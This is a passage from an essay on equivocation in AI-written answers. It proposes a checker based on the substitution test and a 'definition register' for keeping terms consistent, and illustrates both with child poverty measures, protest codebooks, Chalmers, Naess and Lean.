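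Neither study measured how well a model finds contradictions in an answer it has just written. A model that misunderstood a word while writing will probably misunderstand it the same way while checking its own answer. Using a different model may not help much, because Wu and Xiao found that two models tended to miss the same questions when a definition was absent. The models' confidence in those experiments was also a weak indicator of whether they were wrong.

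### A checker based on the substitution test

The substitution test checks for equivocation more directly, by replacing each use of a word with the definition that use relies on. The design below is a proposal for automating the test, not a description of a system that someone has built and tested.

| Step | What the checker does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extract key terms | Lists the terms that link claims, or that link a claim to its source | It misses a switch between near-synonyms, such as "demonstrations" and "protests" |
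| Infer the senses | Finds the definition under which there is reason to believe each claim | The source is missing, so the checker falls back on its default meaning |
| Compare the senses | Looks for a case that fits one definition but not the other | It mistakes a difference in wording for a difference in meaning, or overlooks the cases that matter |
| Re-test the inference | Writes in the definitions and asks whether the conclusion still follows | It accepts a faulty step by assuming a false bridge premise |

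In the child poverty answer, the checker would first pick out "poverty", because the conclusion compares two figures that both use it. It would then open each figure's source and find that the first counts children in families with low cash income before tax, while the second counts those in families with low resources after taxes and benefits. The two senses differ, because a family with income just above the official threshold but resources below the SPM threshold is poor only under the second.

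Inferring the senses is probably the hardest step. If a checker had only the answer, the text would contain "lived in poverty" next to one figure and a plain percentage next to the other, and nothing would show that the measures differ. The checker needs the sources, or at least enough knowledge to match a number to its series. Even that knowledge wouldn't help for 2025, when both measures gave 13.4 percent. If the checker can't establish a sense, it should report that instead of guessing, because a guess would usually make the two uses look the same.

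A model given both figures in one request may interpret "poverty" the same way each time, on the assumption that a sensible writer would use the word consistently. Putting each figure in a separate request avoids this, but the definitions can then differ by chance. The checker could therefore interpret each use several times and flag a possible switch only if the definitions differ more between the two uses than between repeated readings of the same use.

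To compare two definitions, the checker should look for a concrete case that only one of them covers, rather than rely on how similar the wording is. "Three or more people protesting in person" and "a gathering of at least three protesters at a physical location" share few words but cover nearly the same events. Two definitions of a protest that differ only in the phrase "including strikes" look almost identical, but only one of them counts the hospital walkout. Such a case also gives the user something to check.

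A checker shouldn't issue a warning just because it finds two senses of a term. For example, a switch between codebooks does no harm in an answer about a large peaceful march. Re-testing the inference should filter out such cases. The checker could also ask the model to list every extra premise the argument needs, then verify each one in a separate request. This would reduce the risk that the model fills a gap in the argument without stating it.

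Some misleading answers contain no inference to re-test, like the one that put a count of anti-Trump protests beside a national figure for peaceful demonstrations. The checker could write out the conclusion a reader would probably draw and test that. It would have to keep to likely conclusions, because readers could draw some faulty conclusion from almost any two sentences, and testing for all of these would cause many more false alarms.

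A fair test of such a checker would need pairs of answers that differ as little as possible, like the steps that Hong and colleagues had experts repair. For child poverty in 2021 and 2022, one answer could switch measures and give 15.3 and 12.4 percent, while the other kept to the official measure and gave 15.3 and 15.0 percent. The test should also include many harmless changes of sense and many answers with no change, because a checker that flags everything would catch every real switch.

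False alarms matter more when real switches are rare. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 answers contain a harmful switch, and a checker catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the other answers. It would raise 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only about 30 percent of its warnings would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would raise that share to about 80 percent. People could also dismiss each false alarm faster if the checker named both definitions and a case that fits one but not the other.

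## Keeping track of definitions in an answer

A definition register is a running record, kept while a model writes an answer, of what each key term means, where the definition came from and which claims rely on it. Recording definitions during writing is easier than inferring them from the finished answer, because the model's input still contains the pages its figures came from.

The procedure below for keeping track of definitions combines habits from law and research with philosophers' methods for sorting out arguments about words. It is a proposal, like the checker based on the substitution test.

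### Seven steps

1. Find the words that decide the verdict. These are the ones for which another reasonable definition could change the conclusion.
2. Record the definition of each, with its source and version.
3. Tie every figure and claim to one entry in the register.
4. Give each sense its own label if the answer needs more than one.
5. State and check a bridge premise before using a claim about one sense to support a claim about another.
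6. Tell the reader about any change of definition.
7. Carry the register into later turns of the conversation.

The invented answer about child poverty, which reported a fall after the expanded Child Tax Credit ended, fails at step three. The word that decides its verdict is "poverty". "Children" also covers slightly different groups in the two measures, but that difference is probably too small to affect the conclusion, so it needs no entry. A register for the answer would look like this:

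| Label | A child is poor if the family's | Source | Figure in the answer | Figure needed for a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official poverty | cash income before tax is below the official threshold | Census Bureau, official measure | 15.3% in 2021 | 15.0% in 2022 |
| Poverty after taxes and benefits | resources after taxes, benefits and certain expenses are below the SPM threshold | Census Bureau, Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM), as first published | 12.4% in 2022 | 5.2% in 2021 |

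The conclusion compares a figure from the first row with one from the second, so no single entry supports it. A bridge premise could make the comparison valid if the two measures always differed by the same amount, because we could then convert one into the other. But the official rate exceeded the SPM rate by 10.1 percentage points in 2021 and by only 2.6 in 2022.

The answer therefore has to use the SPM row throughout, because the user asked what happened when a tax credit ended, and only the SPM counts tax credits.

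### The repaired answer

> By the measure that counts tax credits and food aid, child poverty in the United States more than doubled after the expanded Child Tax Credit ended, from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022. Pandemic stimulus payments had also stopped, so the end of the credit may not be the only cause. The official rate, which leaves out tax credits, hardly moved.

This answer has 65 words, compared with 43 in the faulty one. Most users don't need to see the register or learn the name of the SPM, but they need to know that the figures count tax credits. The last sentence is for users who have seen the official rate elsewhere and would otherwise think there was a mistake. The answer omits the claim that the credit had done little to reduce poverty, because the only support for it was a fall that never happened.

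Sometimes the figure needed to correct an answer isn't available. *Specifying*, a textbook chapter on clarifying arguments, describes a university that announced 25 percent growth in its libraries over four years, from 4 million volumes to 5 million. A library worker later mentioned that the new total included free government publications for the first time. The chapter recommends paraphrasing each premise in the sense that makes it most reasonable. Here that means labeling the old total "not including free government publications" and the new one "including free government publications." With those labels, it is clear that the growth figure doesn't follow.

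Paraphrasing exposes the fault, but to calculate how much the libraries grew, we also need the number of government publications in the new total. If there were 800,000, the comparable total would be 4.2 million and the growth would be 5 percent. An AI system that can't find the number should explain that the totals aren't comparable and leave out the growth rate.

The same chapter also allows the opposite repair, which keeps a word in one sense throughout, so that the conclusion follows but one of the premises is false. This works as a classroom exercise, but in a factual answer it would attach a figure to a definition that its source didn't use, as in the false statement "The official child poverty rate was 12.4 percent in 2022."

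### Later turns

Suppose the user then asks for the current rate. Both measures gave 13.4 percent for 2025, so the figure alone wouldn't show which one the model had used. With a register, the model can say that the figure is the SPM rate and that this rate has risen by about one point since 2022. If the user then asks whether this is a record low, the answer is yes only by the official measure, so the model should say so if it switches to that measure.

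The version also matters here, because the SPM figures for 2021 and 2022 date from before the correction of July 2026, and the 2025 figure dates from after it. The correction was probably too small to affect this answer, but it could affect a comparison between two years with nearly the same rate.

A language model can use the register only if it is part of the text the model reads. If a system cuts or summarises the early turns of a long conversation, it should copy the register into each new prompt. Even then, the model may write down one definition and apply another, as the experiments on stated definitions showed. The register doesn't prevent this, but a checker can compare later claims with the recorded definitions.

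### Separate labels and forbidden words

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to separate two senses of a word, which he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose two people are arguing about what freedom is. One thinks it is the ability to do what one wants, and the other thinks it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. Chalmers would have them stop using "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. They may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a clearer version of their dispute. If they agree on everything about freedom₁ and freedom₂, they were probably only disagreeing about the word.

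The same technique works on the hypothetical bank and its deposit rule. If racism₁ is personal prejudice and racism₂ is a system with unequal outcomes, both sides can agree that the bank's lending is racism₂ but not racism₁, and then discuss the rule itself.

Subscripts are hard to follow because readers have to remember which number goes with which definition. Descriptive labels such as "prejudice" and "unequal outcomes" are better for most users because they repeat part of the definition every time. The labels also have to be fair, which rules out pairs like "real racism" and "so-called racism" that separate the two senses just as well but favor one of them.

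Chalmers has a more general technique, the method of elimination, in which the parties stop using the disputed word. They then look for a disagreement that they can state without it and that is part of their original dispute. People arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may struggle to find one without saying "planet", which suggests that their argument is verbal. If the parties do find one, at least part of their dispute is real.

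A model could use this method on sources that seem to conflict. Suppose one journalist writes that the hospital walkout was a protest and another writes that it wasn't. If they avoided the word "protest", both might agree that the staff stopped work for a day and stayed at home. The model can then report those facts and explain that the journalists define protests differently. But if one reports that fifty staff stood outside the hospital and the other reports that nobody was there, they disagree about the facts, and giving each journalist's use of "protest" a separate label would hide that disagreement. Chalmers suggests forbidding undisputed synonyms as well, which here would include "demonstration", because the same verbal dispute could otherwise return with the new word.

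Sometimes an answer has to keep the word, for example when a law or contract attaches consequences to it, and then its meaning has to be settled. Chalmers also notes that words such as "torture" and "terrorism" have a rhetorical force that survives careful distinctions. Labels don't remove that force, because a reader who sees "terrorism₁" will still think of terrorism. Describing the events is safer than redefining a loaded word if the answer doesn't need the word. If the user has asked about the word itself, the answer should define it in the same sentence as the verdict, where readers are least likely to miss the definition.

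### Making a term more precise

Stating a definition doesn't always remove the ambiguity that matters. Arne Naess, a Norwegian philosopher, worked out what it means for one wording to be more precise than another, and used the term "precization" for the more precise one. Naess and Gullvåg (1996), in *Vagueness and Ambiguity*, define the relation through the interpretations that an expression allows. If *I*(*A*) is the set of plausible interpretations of expression *A*, then *A* is more precise than *B* when

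*I*(*A*) ⊊ *I*(*B*)

Every plausible interpretation of *A* is also a plausible interpretation of *B*, and *B* has at least one more. Roughly, an interpretation is plausible if many people would treat it as interchangeable with the original expression in many situations.

"The child poverty rate" can mean the official rate, the standard SPM rate or the anchored SPM rate, whose threshold rises only with prices. "The SPM child poverty rate" is more precise because it rules out the official rate and adds no new interpretations, though it could still mean either SPM rate. "The child hardship rate" is not more precise. It may rule out the official rate, but it adds new interpretations, such as the share of families that couldn't pay an unexpected bill. A model that varies its wording for style can easily make an answer less precise in this way.

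The definition refers to how people use expressions, so a wording that is precise for economists may not be precise for everyone else. Naess and his colleagues in Oslo used questionnaires to find out which expressions people treated as synonymous. A developer could test labels similarly, by showing users an answer and asking whether "poor" in that answer includes a family with a low wage but large tax credits.

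A term can be precise in this sense without being specific. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* gives the example of "legally or morally obligatory", which covers both kinds of obligation but has only one meaning. Similarly, "poor under at least one of the two measures" is broad but precise. An answer can use a general term as long as it keeps to that term's one meaning.

According to the same paper, once someone has distinguished two senses of a word, every later statement that uses the word needs an index showing which sense applies. The speakers can drop the index if they accept the relevant claims in both senses, since the distinction then makes no difference. A register can work the same way. Its entries stay in force until the choice of definition no longer affects whether any of the answer's claims is true.

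A user can also misunderstand a definition that the model has stated. In an example from Naess and Gullvåg, one person claims that a welfare society can't exist without socialism. Another objects that several European countries have been welfare societies under non-socialist governments. The first explains that they only meant a social ideology must have strong influence in the country, and the second agrees. But they might later discover that they understand "social ideology" differently and their agreement was only verbal. Naess and Gullvåg conclude that any judgement about whether two people really agree is provisional. If a user replies "I see, so families got poorer", a model should check the reply against the register before agreeing, because the SPM also depends on thresholds and household expenses.

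### Replacing one word with several

A third way to deal with an ambiguous term is to avoid it where precision matters. *On Ambiguity* (Bergstra and Tucker, 2026) does this with the word "fraction", which can mean an expression with a numerator and a denominator, or the number that the expression stands for. The expression 4/6 has an even denominator, but it would be strange to say this of the number, which is the same as 2/3. Someone who mixed the two senses could argue that 4/6 has an even denominator and equals 2/3, so 2/3 has an even denominator.

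Their method is to list the meanings that a term *t* has in some context, introduce a clearly defined new term for each, *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, and then examine what happens to the text when the new terms replace the old one. For fractions, they propose "fracterm" for the expression, "fracvalue" for its value, "fracsign" for the written sign, and "fracsign occurrence" for a single appearance of that sign on a page.

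Bergstra and Tucker keep "fraction" as the name of a category, meaning a bundle of related concepts without a precise definition of its own. An answer can treat "poverty" the same way, keeping the word in the heading and opening sentence as the name of the whole subject and giving each figure its own label. Four new words are a lot to learn in place of one, however, and "fraction" is clear enough for everyday uses such as halving a recipe.

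They also distinguish flexible ambiguity, where a reader can tell from context which meaning applies, from rigid ambiguity, where each community gives the word a single meaning of its own. They expect controversy mainly with rigid ambiguity. Their example is "man" and "woman", which some people define by biological sex and others by gender identity. "Racism" seems to be rigidly ambiguous too. Context may not help a reader from a different community than the writer, so the answer has to give the definition.

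### Definitions need further definitions

Every entry in a register contains words that someone could ask about. The entry for official poverty mentions income, and a definition of income would contain other words that someone could ask about. Lewis's pessimist would see this as proof that nobody can finish defining their terms.

Chalmers says we can repeat the process by forbidding the words in the new sentence as well as the original word. He thinks we can run out of words only when we reach one of a small number of especially primitive concepts. If a language's only moral word were "good", for instance, forbidding it might leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. He calls this vocabulary exhaustion and argues that it is rare in English.

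An answer can stop defining terms much earlier, once it is precise enough for the conversation. "Food aid" in the repaired answer could refer to several programmes, but child poverty rises whichever one is meant, so the term needs no entry. Going further can also make a definition much longer without improving it, as happened in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment.

Some words have no good definition to record. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish, against the biologist Linnaeus, though he accepts that whales have lungs and warm blood. Chalmers uses the example to show that people can disagree about a word when neither has a clear definition of it. A register entry for such a word can list cases instead, such as "includes whales". Cases are also useful when a definition exists. An entry for "protest" such as "includes one person with a placard, excludes strikes" is easy to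 apply, and it would quickly reveal a switch to a codebook that counts strikes but not lone protesters.

### Contracts, codebooks and proof assistants

Lawyers, social scientists and mathematicians already do parts of this. Their strictest tools are proof assistants, programs such as Lean that check mathematical proofs step by step.

| | Contract | Research codebook | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What marks a defined term | Usually a capital letter | A label in the dataset | The term's full name |
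| Borderline cases | Sometimes listed | Usually listed | Only if someone adds examples |
| Who catches a switch | The parties or a court, often after a dispute | Coders and later researchers | The program, before it accepts the proof |
| What happens after a change | The parties sign an amendment | The project issues a new version | Proofs that relied on the old definition may fail |

In a contract, the capital letter in "Trademarks" shows that a definition exists but not what it is. The definition applies only to that contract, and another contract may define the same word differently. It would therefore be risky for an AI answer to mark defined terms only with capital letters, as lawyers do. A short descriptive label is safer because it stays with the claim when someone quotes it.

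Codebooks are better at handling borderline cases and changes over time. The Crowd Counting Consortium's note about dropping labour strikes is a good example. But once the totals are published, a journalist can quote the number of protests without the rules that produced it.

In Lean, the full name of a concept has one definition, and the program rejects any attempt to define it again, so the definition can't change partway through a proof. But one symbol can still stand for several operations. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. For the integers, 2 − 3 is −1. Lean's mathematical library contains a theorem that connects the two kinds of subtraction, but it applies only if the number being subtracted is no larger than the other. Anyone who uses the theorem has to prove that this condition holds, so they can't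 skip the bridge premise.

Lean can't check whether a formal definition matches the ordinary word. Its library defines division of real numbers so that 1/0 equals 0. The convention is convenient and leads to no contradiction, but in ordinary mathematics 1/0 has no value. Someone who doesn't know the convention could misunderstand a theorem that Lean has correctly verified. Bergstra and Tucker discuss number systems that instead give 1/0 a special value of its own.

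People have to judge for themselves whether a formal definition matches the intended meaning, by reading it and trying it on examples. A formal definition of "poverty" could stop an answer from mixing two measures under one name, but no program could prove that the definition captures what the user meant by "poor".

### When tracking is worth its cost

Loose wording is often harmless and sometimes useful. Naess and Gullvåg cite the view that ambiguity helps make language efficient, because it lets the same expressions serve many purposes in different situations. An answer that defined every word would be hard to read, and readers could easily miss the one definition that mattered.

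To decide which words need an entry, we can list the definitions that the sources use and those that likely readers would assume. If they all lead to the same conclusion about a claim, as the definitions in the protest codebooks do for a large peaceful march, the model doesn't need to track which one it uses. If they lead to different conclusions, the model should record the one it is using, which takes some computing time but doesn't take up the reader's time.

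Mentioning the definition in the answer does cost the reader something, so it should meet a higher standard. Let *c* be the cost to each reader of an extra clause, *p* the share of readers whom it saves from a mistake, and *h* the harm that the mistake would do to one of them. The clause is worth including if

*p* × *h* > *c*

A ten-word clause takes about 2.5 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If it saves one reader in twenty from a mistake, it is worth including when the mistake would waste more than 2.5 ÷ 0.05 = 50 seconds of that reader's time. If it saves one reader in a thousand, the mistake would have to waste more than 40 minutes. These figures are illustrative, and the harm from a false belief about public policy is hard to measure in time. But they suggest why a clause about tax credits is worth reading in an answer about child poverty, while a definition of "march" usually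 isn't.

An AI should record which definition of a word it is using when the truth of a claim depends on that choice. It should mention the definition when readers would probably assume a different one and the mistake would matter. An answer that uses two definitions of the same word should nearly always mention both.

Features of the task are a better trigger for this rule than a low confidence score, which the experiments with missing definitions showed to be a poor one. A model should look up definitions when it compares figures from different sources, classifies a borderline case, interprets a law or contract, or uses a politically disputed word. It could skip the register for most casual questions.

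### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published guidelines support the aim of this procedure in general terms. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised its description of model behaviour around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Reporting a trend that comes from mixing two measures falls short of that standard, but the standard doesn't include a method for avoiding the mistake.

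*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes guidance that comes closer. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities where it can and ask for clarification as needed. This would help with a question about "child poverty" that doesn't name a measure. But the guidance concerns what the user meant, and a model could interpret the request correctly and still change the meaning of "poverty" halfway through its answer.

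In *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic explains that it optimised the document for precision over accessibility, and warns that it discusses Claude in terms normally reserved for humans, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". This warning is a small example of announcing an unusual use of words, though it is about how Anthropic wrote the document and isn't an instruction about how Claude should use words in its answers.

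The experiments on definitions offer only indirect evidence about whether a register would work. Wu and Xiao's multiple-choice tests suggest that the model should copy the register's entries from sources where possible instead of making them up. But a model writing freely also has to decide which words to define and then keep to those definitions for several paragraphs.

A direct test could use questions whose sources contain two measures with the same name, like the two child poverty rates. The same model would answer the questions twice, once after writing a register and once after writing an equally long note about something else, in case the extra writing helps by itself. Graders would count the comparisons that mix definitions. The researchers should also ask readers what they concluded from each answer, because even if a register removed every switch of definition from the text, readers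 could still misunderstand what "poverty" meant.
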